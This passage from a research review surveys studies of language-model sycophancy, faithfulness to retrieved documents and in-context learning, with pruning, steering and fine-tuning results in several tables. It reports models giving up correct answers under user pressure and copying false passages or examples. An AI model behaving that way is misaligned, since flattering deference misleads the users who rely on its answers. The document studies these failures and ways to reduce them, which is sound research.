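In a separate test, the researchers repeated the search with claims from reliable sources and no user opinions, then counted how many of the 1,000 weights were also in the sycophancy set.

| Comparison with the sycophancy weights | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Repeated selection with new sycophancy examples | 69.9% | 84.7% |
| Selection from reliable sources | 30.2% | 38.8% |
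| Selection from factual questions with no claims | 0.7% | 1.0% |

An overlap of about a third is substantial, because two random sets of 1,000 weights chosen from billions would share almost none. Even repeated searches for the same behavior don't select exactly the same weights, so the overlap between repeated sycophancy searches is the highest one could reasonably expect. The overlap between the weights for sycophancy and those for following reliable sources is a little under half of that.

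The low overlap with factual recall suggests that the shared weights do more than retrieve facts. But the factual-recall control used open questions, while the other two searches used multiple-choice questions with a claim about one option, so some shared weights might handle the naming of options. The researchers reduced this risk by protecting weights that mattered for ordinary multiple-choice questions, though a control with irrelevant remarks about the options would better test this possibility.

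### What pruning left alone

Pruned models could still learn arbitrary labels from examples. Shapira and colleagues replaced ordinary labels with words such as "foo" and "bar", whose meanings the models had to infer from 8 or 12 examples. After pruning, accuracy on film reviews went from 90 to 88 percent for Llama and from 62 to 68 percent for Qwen. On news topics, Llama went from 42 to 43 percent and Qwen from 35 to 39 percent.

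This is evidence against general damage to in-context learning, but only one of the four comparisons, Llama on film reviews, is a sensitive test. That score started high and barely changed. Guessing would score 50 percent on the reviews and 25 percent on the news topics, so the other three original scores had limited room to fall. With 100 questions per test, a score near 40 percent also has a margin of error of about 10 points.

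Pruning also did not consistently reduce flattery or social validation. The average share of overly positive feedback on users' work rose from 49.4 to 49.9 percent in Llama and from 42.2 to 47.9 percent in Qwen. On open-ended personal questions, the average score for social sycophancy fell by less than 2 points in each model. Scores on some individual tests changed much more, but some rose and others fell, and random pruning also changed one feedback score by 9 points.

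Vennemeyer, Duong and colleagues (2025) found further support for this separation in *Sycophancy Is Not One Thing*. Praise and agreement lay along nearly unrelated directions in a model's activity, and steering could change either with little effect on the other.

The separation between factual and opinion sycophancy is less consistent across models. In Llama-3.1-8B, *Dissociating the Internal Representations of Sycophancy in LLMs* found that the steering directions for the two had a cosine similarity of −0.11, where 1 means identical and 0 means unrelated. In Gemma-3-12B it was 0.84, and steering with either direction changed both behaviors. Llama was one of the two models that Shapira and colleagues pruned, so pruning Gemma in the same way might have had wider effects on how it handles opinions.

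### Opposite errors on one scale

If one shared tendency to update controls how far any claim moves a model's answer, then sycophancy comes from updating too readily, and keeping outdated facts despite a good document comes from not updating readily enough.

Changing the model's overall readiness to accept supplied claims could still help. Suppose the model favors its stored answer by 4 in log-odds, a user's unsupported claim shifts it by 5 toward another answer, and a reliable document shifts it by 7. Both overturn the stored answer. Reducing readiness by 30 percent cuts the shifts to 3.5 and 4.9, so only the document still overturns it. Halving the original readiness cuts them to 2.5 and 3.5, so neither does. The best setting depends on how firmly the model holds each fact, so no single setting would be right for every question.

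Nobody appears to have replicated the pruning experiment or published a direct reply to it. But Ma, Zou and colleagues (2026) asked a similar question two months earlier in *Sycophancy Suppression Can Impair Rational Updating*, using evidence closer to what a retrieval system supplies. When a model answered wrongly, they gave it a reference note, often a passage from Wikipedia. When it answered correctly, the user endorsed a wrong answer and asked, "Are you sure?" The table gives average percentages over four sets of questions.

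| Model | Gave up a right answer under pressure | Corrected a wrong answer from a note | Corrected it when the user stated the note as a belief |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 17.1 | 53.7 | 40.0 |
| Gemma-3-4B | 49.9 | 59.8 | 44.7 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 70.5 | 60.7 | 53.9 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 73.6 | 64.1 | 55.6 |

The models rank in the same order in every column, as a single scale would predict. But their rates of giving in to pressure differ by 56 points, while their rates of correction from a note differ by only 10. Qwen3-8B resisted pressure far better than the Llama models and was only slightly worse at learning from a note. Between Opus 5 and Sonnet 5, by contrast, both rates differed by similarly large amounts.

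All four models were also less likely to accept the same note when the user presented it as a personal belief. If the models were mainly sycophantic, they should have accepted it more often.

Training against pressure reduced yielding in 12 combinations of model and dataset. In 9 of these, at least one of the two correction rates also fell, as expected if one mechanism controls both yielding and correction. With Llama-3.1-8B on a fact-checking dataset, yielding fell by 32.9 points and correction from a note by 53.7. On PopQA, however, the same kind of training lowered the model's yielding by 41.9 points and raised its correction rate by 9.6. A single mechanism could not produce both results, since weakening it should have reduced correction in both cases.

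*When Correct Beliefs Collapse* (2026), a medical study, found the same general tension between accepting valid corrections and standing firm against pressure without evidence. It compared three training methods on both. One produced a model that accepted 98 percent of valid corrections but met the combined standard on only 36 percent of questions. The model trained with the firmest method met that standard on 90 percent of questions but accepted only 60 percent of valid corrections.

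### What the internal comparisons leave open

Ma and colleagues also found extensive overlap between the two behaviors inside the models they tested. The 50 feed-forward neurons most involved in one behavior included 38 to 90 percent of the 50 most involved in the other, depending on the model and dataset. The average cosine similarity between the two steering directions ranged from 0.40 to 0.84.

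Some of this overlap may arise only because the model received a second message. The researchers compared each response with one in which there was no such message, so activity that reflects any further message would appear on both lists. Comparing with a neutral follow-up, such as a request to answer again, would have helped to exclude that activity. The researchers acknowledge that their patching experiments tested each behavior separately and did not test whether the two share a mechanism.

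Correction and sycophancy are at least partly separable. When Ma and colleagues removed the component shared by the two steering directions, the number of settings that improved correction without increasing sycophancy rose from 5 to 10 out of 36. The gain was modest, and Qwen3-8B had only one such setting.

Vennemeyer and colleagues report a cleaner separation between agreement with false claims, agreement with true claims, and praise. In Qwen3-30B, steering changed agreement with false claims by an average of 16.6 points, while the largest average effect on either of the other two was about 1 point. The directions for agreement with true and false claims were nearly identical in early layers and diverged later, which suggests that they share an early signal.

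But the main experiments used only questions that the models could already answer, so a model could agree with a true claim without learning from it. Shapira's pruning experiment included questions that the models first got wrong, which makes it a better test of whether reducing sycophancy harms useful updating. The two results are therefore compatible.

The pruning evidence comes from only two models, with 7 and 8 billion parameters, whereas the private-grader test used much larger commercial ones. The sources in the pruning experiments made one-sentence assertions, so the results don't show how pruning affects the use of a long retrieved passage. Ma's notes are closer to such a passage, but they always supported the correct answer, so they can't show whether a model would reject a bad document.

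The connection with flipped labels has not been tested. To learn that "negative" marks a favorable review, a model must overcome a strong prior, whereas learning the same about "foo" doesn't require changing an existing meaning. If the pruned weights support updating in general, pruned models should need more flipped examples before they switch. In Bigelow's formula, halving the weight of each example would raise the crossover in the earlier illustration from 16 examples to 64. If the weights are used only for claims about answers, pruning should make little difference. Shapira and colleagues already had the pruned models and a film-review task, so the experiment would need little more than swapping "positive" and "negative" in the examples.

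## Training fixes made for one kind of conflict

Researchers have mostly tried to fix the three conflicts separately, with training data built for each. The most important choice in building this data is the target answer, because training makes the model more likely to give that answer. Data meant to stop a model ignoring documents uses the document's answer as the target, while data meant to stop it giving in to users uses the answer the user disputes.

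### Passages with substituted answers

Longpre and colleagues both trained and tested models on passages with swapped names. In one such passage, the fashion designer Mary Quant guards the gates of heaven instead of Saint Peter, so the target answer to a question about who you meet there is "Mary Quant". Training minimizes the usual loss, −log p, on the target answer.

Adding these passages enlarged the Natural Questions training set by a quarter. T5's memorization ratio fell from 29.5 to 2.6 percent on the training questions and from 27.1 to 1.9 percent on new questions with familiar answers. Accuracy on unaltered passages rose from 32.9 to 40.0 percent on questions with unfamiliar answers and from 21.4 to 25.8 percent on news questions. On the training questions, accuracy dropped from 70.9 to 64.9 percent, presumably because the model had been answering some of them from memory.

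This training set still contained retrieved passages that lacked the answer, and such passages had made T5 rely more on memory. *DisentQA* (Neeman, Aharoni and colleagues, 2022) and *Large Language Models with Controllable Working Memory* (Li, Rawat and colleagues, 2022) changed the targets for these passages. The table shows all three methods applied to a training item from *DisentQA* that asks what country borders both Belarus and Romania.

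| Passage | Longpre and colleagues | Neeman and colleagues | Li and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Says that Ukraine does | Ukraine | From the passage: Ukraine. From memory: Ukraine | Ukraine |
| The same, with "Brazil" swapped in | Brazil | From the passage: Brazil. From memory: Ukraine | Brazil |
| Lacks the answer | Ukraine | From the passage: unanswerable. From memory: Ukraine | Whatever the model said before training, with no passage |

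With ordinary training, Neeman's 11-billion-parameter T5 model gave the swapped-in answer 66.8 percent of the time. Adding swapped passages to the training data raised this to 79.6 percent, and adding unanswerable items as well raised it to 85.0 percent. Accuracy on unaltered passages fell slightly, from 79.3 to 78.3 percent.

The version that gave two answers did just as well, but it learned to keep them apart only when trained on the full mixture of items. It gave the same answer twice for 92 percent of the swapped passages when the unanswerable items were left out of training, and for 18 percent when they were included. One weakness of the method is that the target for the answer "from memory" is always the correct one, whether or not the model had already learned it, so the training may add facts to the model's memory as well as teach it to report facts already there.

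Li and colleagues avoided this by using each model's own earlier answer as the target for irrelevant passages. In one of their swapped passages, officials dissolve the Warsaw Pact at a meeting in Russia instead of Hungary, and the target is "Russia (from context)". The label in brackets shows whether the model treated the passage as relevant. After this training, Google's 540-billion-parameter PaLM was 24 times as good at following swapped passages as a version trained with the correct answer for every passage, relevant or not. It was also six times as good at not drawing answers from irrelevant passages. Training on false passages did not noticeably teach PaLM the falsehoods. With no passage in the prompt, its answers matched the planted ones 0.7 percent of the time, up from 0.6.

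Much of the improvement came without training on false passages. A T5 model with ordinary training followed swapped passages 37 percent of the time. The figure rose to 69 percent after the researchers corrected the targets for irrelevant passages and dropped a dataset whose passages often failed to support its answers. This fits Goyal's later finding that instruction tuning weakens context-following through examples whose context adds little.

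### Rewarding the document's answer

These early experiments trained models to produce a given answer. *Context-DPO* (Bi, Huang and colleagues, 2024) instead uses pairs of responses, one to encourage and one to discourage. One item asks who is the head of state of the country where the footballer Bobby Moore holds citizenship. In the accompanying passage, Moore is American and Željko Komšić leads the United States. The encouraged response, labelled "faithful", uses reasoning based on the passage to reach Komšić, while the discouraged one, labelled "stubborn", uses reasoning based on real facts to reach Charles III.

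The method uses direct preference optimization (DPO), a form of preference optimization that needs no separate reward model. For each pair, the loss is

−log σ(β × [log(π(faithful) / π₀(faithful)) − log(π(stubborn) / π₀(stubborn))])

Here π is the probability the model in training gives to a response, π₀ is the probability it gave before training, and β sets how strongly the loss responds to changes in π. The function σ turns log-odds into a probability. The loss starts at log 2 and falls as the faithful response becomes more likely relative to the stubborn one.

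On questions that needed one fact from the passage, the share of answers that followed the passage rose from 24.0 to 74.3 percent for Qwen2-7B, from 35.8 to 69.7 percent for Llama-3-8B and from 61.5 to 92.3 percent for Llama-2-7B. Fine-tuning on the faithful responses alone had almost no effect, leaving Qwen2-7B at 24.8 percent. That is hard to reconcile with Longpre's results and may reflect how Bi and colleagues ran the comparison. In *Teaching Large Language Models to Maintain Contextual Faithfulness*, Si, Zhao and colleagues (2025) tested Llama-3-8B on the same benchmark. Ordinary fine-tuning raised its score from 49.2 to 65.1 percent, and Context-DPO raised it to 66.3 percent.

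Si and colleagues also found that Context-DPO lowered the model's score from 52.0 to 37.5 percent on FaithEval, whose multiple-choice questions come with fabricated passages. Their own method, CANOE, uses more varied data. GPT-4o wrote 10,000 questions and passages from facts in Wikidata, a public database. Some passages state the answer directly, some require several steps of reasoning, some mix in unrelated material and some contradict the facts.

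CANOE trains by reinforcement learning. The model writes its reasoning, a long answer and a short answer, then earns up to three points:

- one if the short answer matches the target
- one if the model can find the target answer when its own long answer replaces the passage
- one for using the required format

If the question is where Super Mario comes from, the long answer might be "Super Mario originated from Japan" and the short one "Japan". If the passage named another country, the model would have to name that country to earn the first point. The second point exists because models rewarded only for short answers started copying phrases from the passage and lost the ability to write longer replies.

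Si and colleagues report that CANOE improved Llama-3-8B's overall score on 11 tasks by 22.6 percent. A 7-billion-parameter CANOE model had a higher average than GPT-4o and OpenAI's o1. However, some of these tasks count a passage's false answer as correct. GPT-4o scored 79.6 percent when passages were accurate and 42.7 percent when they were false, so its average may be lower partly because it did not repeat false claims.

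Later work kept using such data. *Beyond Black-Box Interventions* (2025) trains on the passages from Context-DPO's benchmark, most of which are false, so that fine-tuning doesn't make the model rely more on memory.

### What reinforcement learning can't reach

CANOE's algorithm, GRPO, has the model attempt each question several times and compares each attempt's reward with the group's average. If two of eight attempts give the document's answer and score 1, while the other six score 0, the average is 0.25. Before any rescaling, training then pushes toward the two successes with a weight of 0.75 and away from the others with a weight of 0.25. If all eight attempts give the stored answer, their rewards all equal the average, so they provide no reward signal for training.

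Sanchez-Corcuera, Zulaika and colleagues (2026), in *RL Can Only Reinforce What It Sees Succeed*, measured how much this matters. They trained small models from scratch on 9 million simple puzzle games, so they knew exactly how strong each prior was. In a typical puzzle, a key opens a chest 80 percent of the time. But in 5 percent of cases the lock has changed, and only a hammer will work. After two failures with the key, Bayes' rule puts the probability of a changed lock at

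0.05 / (0.05 + 0.95 × 0.2²) = 57 percent

The hammer is the better bet once this probability passes about 44 percent, so a player should try the key twice and then switch.

Before reinforcement learning, the models chose the hammer 22 percent of the time after one failure and 56 percent after two, roughly matching the probability that the lock had changed. Rewarding them for escaping changed those rates to 10 and 77 percent. The reward therefore made the models rely more on the prior when the evidence was weak and less when it was strong.

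This worked only if the models already switched often enough. When the switch appeared in 1 of every 23 decisions after two failures in the training games, 9 of 10 runs with small groups learned it. At 1 in 232 or rarer, none of 90 runs did, and the models became even less likely to switch. Learning depended on the number of groups in which at least one attempt switched and won. A run with about 35 such groups had an even chance of learning the switch, so more training could help. At the 1-in-232 level, 15 of 20 runs learned it with four to eight times as many attempts.

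CANOE had little trouble with this problem because Llama-3-8B already gave the false passage's answer about half the time. Training would be harder for a fact that the model almost always answers from memory. If it gave the document's answer once in 100 attempts, only 8 percent of groups of eight attempts would contain a success. The models in the puzzle experiments had at most 85 million parameters, so the threshold of 35 groups may not apply to a large language model.

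### Adjusting the answer without training

Context-aware decoding leaves the model's weights alone and changes how software picks each word. Shi, Han and colleagues introduced it in *Trusting Your Evidence* (2023). The software runs the model twice, once with the document and once without, and combines the two sets of scores:

adjusted score = (1 + α) × score with document − α × score without document

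The number α sets the strength of the adjustment. For two rival answers, let L₁ be the log-odds of the document's answer over the stored one when the document is present, and L₀ the log-odds when it is absent. The formula then becomes

adjusted log-odds = L₁ + α(L₁ − L₀)

The bracket is the change the document has already caused, and the method adds α times that change again.

Suppose a model strongly favors Canberra over Sydney, with L₀ = −4. A document naming Sydney raises this value by 3, to L₁ = −1, but the model still favors Canberra.

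| α | Adjusted log-odds | Probability of Sydney |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (no adjustment) | −1 | 27% |
| 0.11 (adaptive) | −0.7 | 34% |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 62% |
| 1 | 2 | 88% |

The adaptive value comes from AdaCAD, which Wang, Prasad and colleagues introduced in 2024. It recalculates α for every word as the Jensen–Shannon divergence between the model's predictions with and without the document. This measure runs from 0, when the two sets of predictions are identical, to 1, when they have nothing in common. In the example, both sets favor Canberra, so the divergence is small and AdaCAD barely changes the prediction.

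Setting α to 1 doubles the weight of the document's evidence. This corrects a model that gives documents half the weight they deserve, but it's too much for a model that already weighs them correctly. AdaCAD sets α by how much the predictions with and without the document differ, not by how reliable the document is, so a persuasive false document can produce a large α.

### Labels that mean nothing

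The main fixes for in-context learning train a model on prompts made of examples. In MetaICL, which Min, Lewis and colleagues introduced in 2021, each training prompt contains several solved examples of a task and one new input, and the loss is again −log p, computed on the new input's label. Training on many tasks teaches the model to work out a task from its examples. But when the labels are ordinary words, the model can often guess the task from those words alone.

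*Symbol tuning improves in-context learning in language models* removes that shortcut. It deletes the instructions and replaces the labels with arbitrary symbols, which may be numbers, strings of letters or unrelated words. Applied to film reviews, a training item might look like this:

| Review | Label |
|---|---|
| "A warm and funny film" | foo |
| "Two hours I want back" | bar |
| "The best acting of the year" | ? (target: foo) |

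Another item could use "bar" for praise, so a symbol has no meaning without the examples. The training data came from 22 datasets and used about 30,000 symbols, with 2 to 10 examples of each label per prompt. The researchers trained three sizes of Flan-PaLM.

Accuracy on new tasks with arbitrary labels and no instructions rose by 8.6 percentage points at 8 billion parameters, 9.8 at 62 billion and 5.5 at 540 billion. The models also got better at inferring rules for changing lists, such as "remove the last element", from examples, although the training contained no such tasks. The smallest model gained 18.2 points on these list tasks.

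The training included no flipped labels either, but the models followed them more often afterwards. Accuracy, scored against the flipped labels, rose by 26.5 points in the smallest model, 33.7 in the middle one and 34.0 in the largest. These gains are large, but accuracy started very low, and the average was still close to chance after training.

Symbol tuning could have done this by strengthening the influence of the examples or by weakening the influence of the labels' usual meanings, the two effects that Gao and Gao measured. The 62- and 540-billion-parameter models became slightly more accurate with ordinary labels, so they evidently retained the usual meanings, and most of their improvement probably came from better use of the examples. The smallest model became 6 to 7 points less accurate with ordinary labels, which suggests that it had partly stopped using the labels' meanings. An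 average accuracy near chance is consistent with the two influences now roughly cancelling out.

The amount of symbol tuning also mattered more for flipped labels than for other tests. When the researchers mixed it with instruction tuning, a 16 percent share of symbol tuning was enough for most of the gains on arbitrary labels, but the models kept getting better at following flipped labels as that share rose.

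### Opinions that carry no information

The best-known training data against sycophancy comes from *Simple synthetic data reduces sycophancy in large language models* (2023), by Jerry Wei and colleagues. They turned labelled text into true and false claims and added a user's opinion about each one. For example, a user might disagree that "A warm and funny film" is a positive review and ask whether the model agrees that it is. The target answer is "Agree", because the claim is true. In other examples the user is right, so the user's opinion doesn't predict the correct answer.

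In Bayesian terms, the user's opinion then has a weight of zero, so a model can reduce its loss only by judging the claim itself. The researchers left out claims that the model couldn't judge when the prompt contained no user opinion, since it might have learned to answer those at random. Light fine-tuning on this data made Flan-PaLM models less sycophantic on prompts they had not been trained on.

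Ordinary fine-tuning can change every weight in a model. *From Yes-Men to Truth-Tellers* (2024) introduces pinpoint tuning, which finds the components that most affect sycophancy, less than 5 percent of the total, and trains only those. The goal is for the model to keep a correct answer when a user challenges it. Wang and colleagues describe the method as targeting the internal representations behind sycophancy. Pinpoint tuning reduced sycophancy more than ordinary fine-tuning did, with little effect on other abilities.

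### The same answer with and without the cue

Consistency training doesn't require knowing the correct answers. In *Bias-Augmented Consistency Training Reduces Biased Reasoning in Chain-of-Thought* (Chua, Rees and colleagues, 2024), the model first answers a plain question. The researchers then add to the question a remark in which the user suggests a randomly chosen option, and train the model to give its original reply.

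One question is about how an oil spill affects plants. Without a suggested answer in the prompt, GPT-3.5 reasoned that spills reduce the supply of nutrients and chose A. When the prompt suggested B, the model argued that oil can break down and increase the supply of nutrients. The training example pairs the prompt suggesting B with the reasoning that led to A.

Chua and colleagues measured how much more often a model chose a wrong option when the prompt suggested it. Training on 10,000 prompts with wrong suggestions, plus 10,000 ordinary requests, reduced this increase from 23 to 3 percentage points on new sets of questions. Training instead on the model's own replies to prompts without suggestions reduced it only to 16 points. The training with wrong suggestions also reduced how often the model changed a correct answer when a user asked "Are you sure?", from 50 to 17 percent.

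The training target is the model's own answer, even when that answer is wrong. If a model answers 75 percent of four-option questions correctly and the suggestions are random, about 6 percent of the items will train it to reject a correct suggestion, which none of the items in Wei's data do.

Irpan, Turner and colleagues (2025), in *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks*, tested this method on newer models and added one that works on internal activity. A sample prompt reads "I like answer A, but what do you think?", followed by a question about 2 + 2 in which A is 5 and B is 4. The new method, activation consistency training, minimizes

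average over layers and positions of ‖h(with cue) − h₀(without cue)‖²

where h is the residual stream of the model in training and h₀ is that of the original model. The average covers only the text that both prompts share at the end, after the user's remark. The model therefore learns to process the question as if the remark were absent, without ever training on an answer.

The table shows how often each model avoided the user's wrong suggestion, in percent. The DPO version preferred the reply to the plain prompt over the reply to the prompt with the cue.

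| Model | Before training | Consistent replies | Consistent activity | DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 48.9 | 61.7 | 64.0 | 72.0 |
| Gemma 2 27B | 70.4 | 80.0 | 82.4 | 71.9 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 62.1 | 74.0 | 73.3 | 66.1 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 67.8 | 79.5 | 80.1 | 72.5 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 86.0 | 89.2 | 86.7 | 73.0 |

Both kinds of consistency training improved the Gemma models by 10 to 15 points. Gemini 2.5 Flash started with less sycophancy and gained at most 3 points, while DPO made it worse. MMLU scores, which measure general knowledge, stayed within 3 points of their original level in every consistency-trained model. But training Gemini with old GPT-3.5 replies as the targets cut its MMLU score from 90.3 to 66.4 percent.

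### Opposite pushes on the same claim

Two of these fixes reward opposite responses to the same false claim. When a document says that the capital of Australia is Sydney, faithfulness training rewards the answer "Sydney". When a user says it, consistency training rewards "Canberra", the answer the model gives when the user's remark is left out. Symbol tuning resembles faithfulness training because it rewards a model for taking the meaning of its labels from the prompt.

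Suppose a model has only one setting for how much it trusts claims. It starts out favoring Canberra over Sydney by 4 in log-odds, and any claim naming Sydney moves it by w toward Sydney. Faithfulness training raises w, and training against sycophancy lowers it. With equal numbers of both kinds of training item, w settles at 4, where the model picks each city half the time whether a document or a user makes the claim. If the model has separate settings for documents and users, training can raise one and lower the other. Shapira's pruning results suggest that the tested models fall between these two cases.

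Models don't learn to judge reliability from either faithfulness training or training against sycophancy. In faithfulness training, the relevant passage always gives the target answer, however absurd, and in training against sycophancy, the user's opinion is never useful evidence. In real use, documents are sometimes wrong and users often know things the model doesn't. Li and colleagues proposed training models to rank several sources, with trusted documents above stored knowledge and less reliable ones below it, but their data treated all relevant passages as equally trustworthy.

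Training a model to resist users' suggestions can also affect how it treats worked examples. Chua's consistency training used only user suggestions, but it also made GPT-3.5 less likely to copy a mislabelled example in its prompt, lowering that bias from 36 to 10 percentage points. Ignoring the label was correct because it was a mistake, but in a flipped-label test the correct response would be to follow it. Irpan and colleagues acknowledge the general risk that models trained to ignore irrelevant cues may learn to ignore too much.

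## Which training fixes carry over

A training fix carries over if training a model on one kind of conflict also improves its behavior in another. For example, training on conflicts with documents would carry over if the model also learned flipped labels more readily. A weaker form of transfer is improvement on the same kind of conflict with new questions, new wording or a new source.

Tests of transfer also have to check that the model still changes its answer when it should. *Room to Reconsider* (2026) found that the result of this check depends on how much the model is allowed to write. When a model couldn't finish reasoning, giving in to users and correcting its own mistakes behaved like one tendency, and suppressing one also suppressed the other. When it had room to reason, they behaved like separate tendencies, and self-correction became the larger effect.

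Whether pushback lowers accuracy overall depends on how often the model was right at first, how often it gives up right answers, and how often it corrects wrong ones. If a model answers 80 percent of questions correctly, and pushback makes it give up 10 percent of its right answers and correct 50 percent of its wrong ones, it loses 8 points of accuracy and gains 10, for a net gain of 2.

### Better in-context learning, worse judgment

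In *When Context Misleads* (September 2026), Li and colleagues trained four open models to learn better from examples, then tested whether they had also become more likely to apply false rules to the real world. They compared MetaICL, symbol tuning and their own method, Jurisdiction In-Context Learning (J-ICL), using the same underlying tasks and training budget.

Each cell below gives two percentages. The first is accuracy on ICLEval, a set of 2,040 copying and rule-learning problems with valid examples. The second is the Reality Rate, which leaves out answers that match neither rule.

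| Model | No extra training | MetaICL | Symbol tuning | J-ICL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 67.21 / 27.66 | 72.55 / 22.89 | 68.68 / 26.40 | 73.14 / 27.43 |
| Qwen3-8B | 69.66 / 27.51 | 75.93 / 24.26 | 74.85 / 9.77 | 76.03 / 33.95 |
| Qwen3-14B | 72.25 / 24.12 | 74.02 / 22.32 | 77.16 / 8.30 | 78.38 / 36.87 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 64.31 / 20.50 | 68.04 / 4.28 | 64.66 / 20.25 | 69.25 / 43.33 |

In the two larger Qwen models, symbol tuning improved in-context learning but cut the Reality Rate by about two-thirds. Training a model to follow its examples more closely can evidently make it follow bad ones too. J-ICL improved both scores on three of the four models, but even at its best Reality Rate, 43.33 percent, the model still followed the false rule more often than the real one.

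J-ICL barely changed the Reality Rate on Qwen3-4B. Symbol tuning changed neither score much on Llama-3.1-8B, so we can't tell from that result whether symbol tuning has a downside when it works. MetaICL's collapse on Llama came mostly from a rise in answers that matched neither rule. The real rule's share of all answers fell from 17.66 to 3.14 percent, while the false rule's share rose only from 68.49 to 70.29 percent.

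### Training on rules that don't apply

J-ICL adds training items in which the examples consistently follow a rule that does not apply to the question. In one group of items, the model must count the letter "a" in a sentence, and the correct count is 6.

| Version | What the prompt says | Counts in the examples | Target answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| The rule applies | The examples use ordinary letter counting | 4, 4, 1 | 6 |
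| The rule does not apply | The user privately proposed adding 1 to every count, but the standard rule still holds | 5, 5, 2 | 6 |
| The same, reworded | The user designed a program that adds 1, but nobody has deployed it | 5, 5, 2 | 6 |

The training data contain 16,875 such groups, with 33,419 versions in which the rule does not apply. Each training step combines three losses, all computed only on the final answer:

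loss = (1 − a − b) × L(ordinary items) + a × L(applies / does not apply) + b × L(two versions that do not apply)

The second loss comes from pairs like the first two rows of the table, and the third from pairs like the last two. In the main settings for Qwen3-8B, the weights on the three losses started at 0.60, 0.05 and 0.35, and shifted slightly toward the two pair-based losses during training.

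A weakness of the pairs is that the target is always the ordinary answer. A model that ignored the examples and counted normally would get all three versions right, so the pairs can't teach it to follow a surprising rule that does apply. The ordinary items may teach this, since some of them use labels that a particular dataset defines. J-ICL models still learn from valid examples, as their ICLEval scores show, but Li and colleagues did not run a flipped-label test.

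### What the extra items contribute

Qwen3-8B retrained without any items whose rule does not apply had a Reality Rate of 17.25 percent, 10 points below the model with no extra training. Ordinary training on examples therefore made this model more gullible, and adding those items more than reversed the drop.

Removing the pairs in which neither rule applies lowered the Reality Rate from 33.95 to 26.22 percent. Removing the pairs that contrast the two cases lowered it only to 31.11 percent. Keeping all the items but not presenting them in pairs lowered it to 32.66 percent, so the pairing itself mattered little for resisting false rules. It seems to have mattered more for in-context learning, since the ICLEval score dropped by 4.09 points without it.

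On Qwen3-4B, raising the Reality Rate conflicted with preserving in-context learning. Increasing the proportion of training items whose rule does not apply, from 40 to 60 percent, raised the Reality Rate from 27.43 to 34.71 percent but lowered the ICLEval score from 73.14 to 62.89, which is worse than with no extra training. Doubling the learning rate had a similar effect, with a Reality Rate of 38.75 percent and an ICLEval score of 65.29. Li and colleagues chose the settings that best preserved in-context learning, which partly explains this model's flat result in the main comparison.

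They also checked whether J-ICL had only taught the model to recognize certain phrases. In all 3,500 benchmark questions, they rewrote the statement about where the rule applies, using 33 templates that did not occur in training. J-ICL's advantage over the original Qwen3-8B was 6.44 points with the original wording, 7.20 after light edits and 4.95 after reordering. It fell to 3.21 points, about half the original advantage, when the new statement shared little vocabulary with the old one.

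In another test, the prompt said that the rule did apply, and called it either private or official. A model that had learned to distrust anything "private" would follow the rule less often when it was called private. J-ICL's rate of following the rule differed by only 0.03 percentage points between the two labels, and 96.77 percent of its answers stayed the same. The original model's rate differed by just 0.14 points, so J-ICL avoided introducing this bias but had almost none to remove.

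The training data did not include the benchmark's false theories, and its conflicting rules mostly came from simple changes such as adding 1 or reversing a list. J-ICL therefore carried over from artificial rules to pseudoscience. But some training items contained a confidently stated personal theory, much like the benchmark's. Li and colleagues did not test whether the benefit extends to documents or to ordinary sycophancy.

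### Training on users and documents together

In *How Large Language Models Balance Internal Knowledge with User and Document Assertions*, Li and colleagues fine-tuned Llama3-8B-Instruct and Qwen3-8B on common-sense and math questions in two ways. One used the questions alone. The other left 30 percent of the questions unchanged and added right or wrong claims from a user, a document or both to the rest. The training target was always the correct answer.

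| Model | Training | Correct with no claim | Kept a right answer against a wrong claim | Accepted a correct claim after a wrong answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama3-8B | None | 54% | 25% | 86% |
| Llama3-8B | Questions alone | 64% | 38% | 79% |
| Llama3-8B | Mixed claims | 64% | 59% | 65% |
| Qwen3-8B | None | 66% | 18% | 92% |
| Qwen3-8B | Questions alone | 76% | 31% | 88% |
| Qwen3-8B | Mixed claims | 75% | 67% | 65% |

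Training on the questions alone, with no claims included, made both models 13 points better at resisting wrong claims. Practice probably made their own answers firmer. Mixed training had a much larger effect, but it also made the models reject many more correct claims.

Whether mixed training improves accuracy overall depends on how often the claims in the prompt are correct. For Qwen3-8B, it raised accuracy from 10.7 to 51.7 percent when the claims were wrong and lowered it from 96.7 to 89.6 percent when they were correct. Leaving aside prompts in which the sources disagree, the gain outweighs the loss only if fewer than about 85 percent of the claims are correct. A search system that retrieves good documents could easily exceed that, and the training would then make its answers less accurate overall.

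The data also gave the models no reason to trust documents more than users. In prompts with a single claim, the claim was right twice as often as it was wrong, whether it came from a document or a user. The models could improve only by judging each claim against their own view of the question.

The training and test questions came from the same two datasets and used the same kinds of claim, so the experiment does not show that the fix carries over to questions from another source or to another kind of conflict. Scores on two other benchmarks, which test general ability, changed by about 2 points at most. The models also had to answer with a single letter and no reasoning. *Room to Reconsider* found that resistance and correction were most closely linked under this condition.

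### Rewarding consistent probabilities

*BASIL*, by contrast, needs no answer key. It asks a model for the probability of an outcome, such as how a negotiation will end or whether people in a certain country would find an action acceptable. The prompt includes evidence and either no opinion, the user's opinion, or a named third person's.

The first metric measures how much extra influence the user has:

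user effect = log-odds with the user's opinion − log-odds with the third person's opinion

If the model treats both people as equally informative, the user effect is zero. The second metric is how much adding an opinion to the prompt increases the model's root-mean-square error, its typical distance from the probability that Bayes' rule gives based on the model's own estimates. The researchers get these estimates by asking the model how likely the outcome is before it sees the evidence, and how likely the evidence would be if the outcome did or did not happen.

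This second metric works better for opinions that carry no information than for expert advice, because its Bayesian answer accounts for the evidence but not the opinion. A model that gives some weight to a well-informed user's opinion may therefore score as less rational.

The researchers used the Bayesian answer to train Llama 3.2 1B in two ways. BayesSFT selects 200 cases from each of three tasks, choosing those where the model came closest to its own Bayesian answer when the prompt contained no opinion. It then trains the model to state the same probability in all three conditions. BayesDPO shows the model two candidate probabilities and rewards the one closer to the Bayesian answer.

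BayesSFT reduced the user effect from 1.163 to 0.120, so attributing an opinion to the user rather than a third person multiplied the odds by 1.1, down from 3.2. But the third person's influence rose from about zero to 0.657, which nearly doubles the odds. When the researchers asked each question five times, the user's total influence, measured against a prompt with no opinion, rose from 0.505 to 0.774. Comparing the user only with a third person would have hidden this increase.

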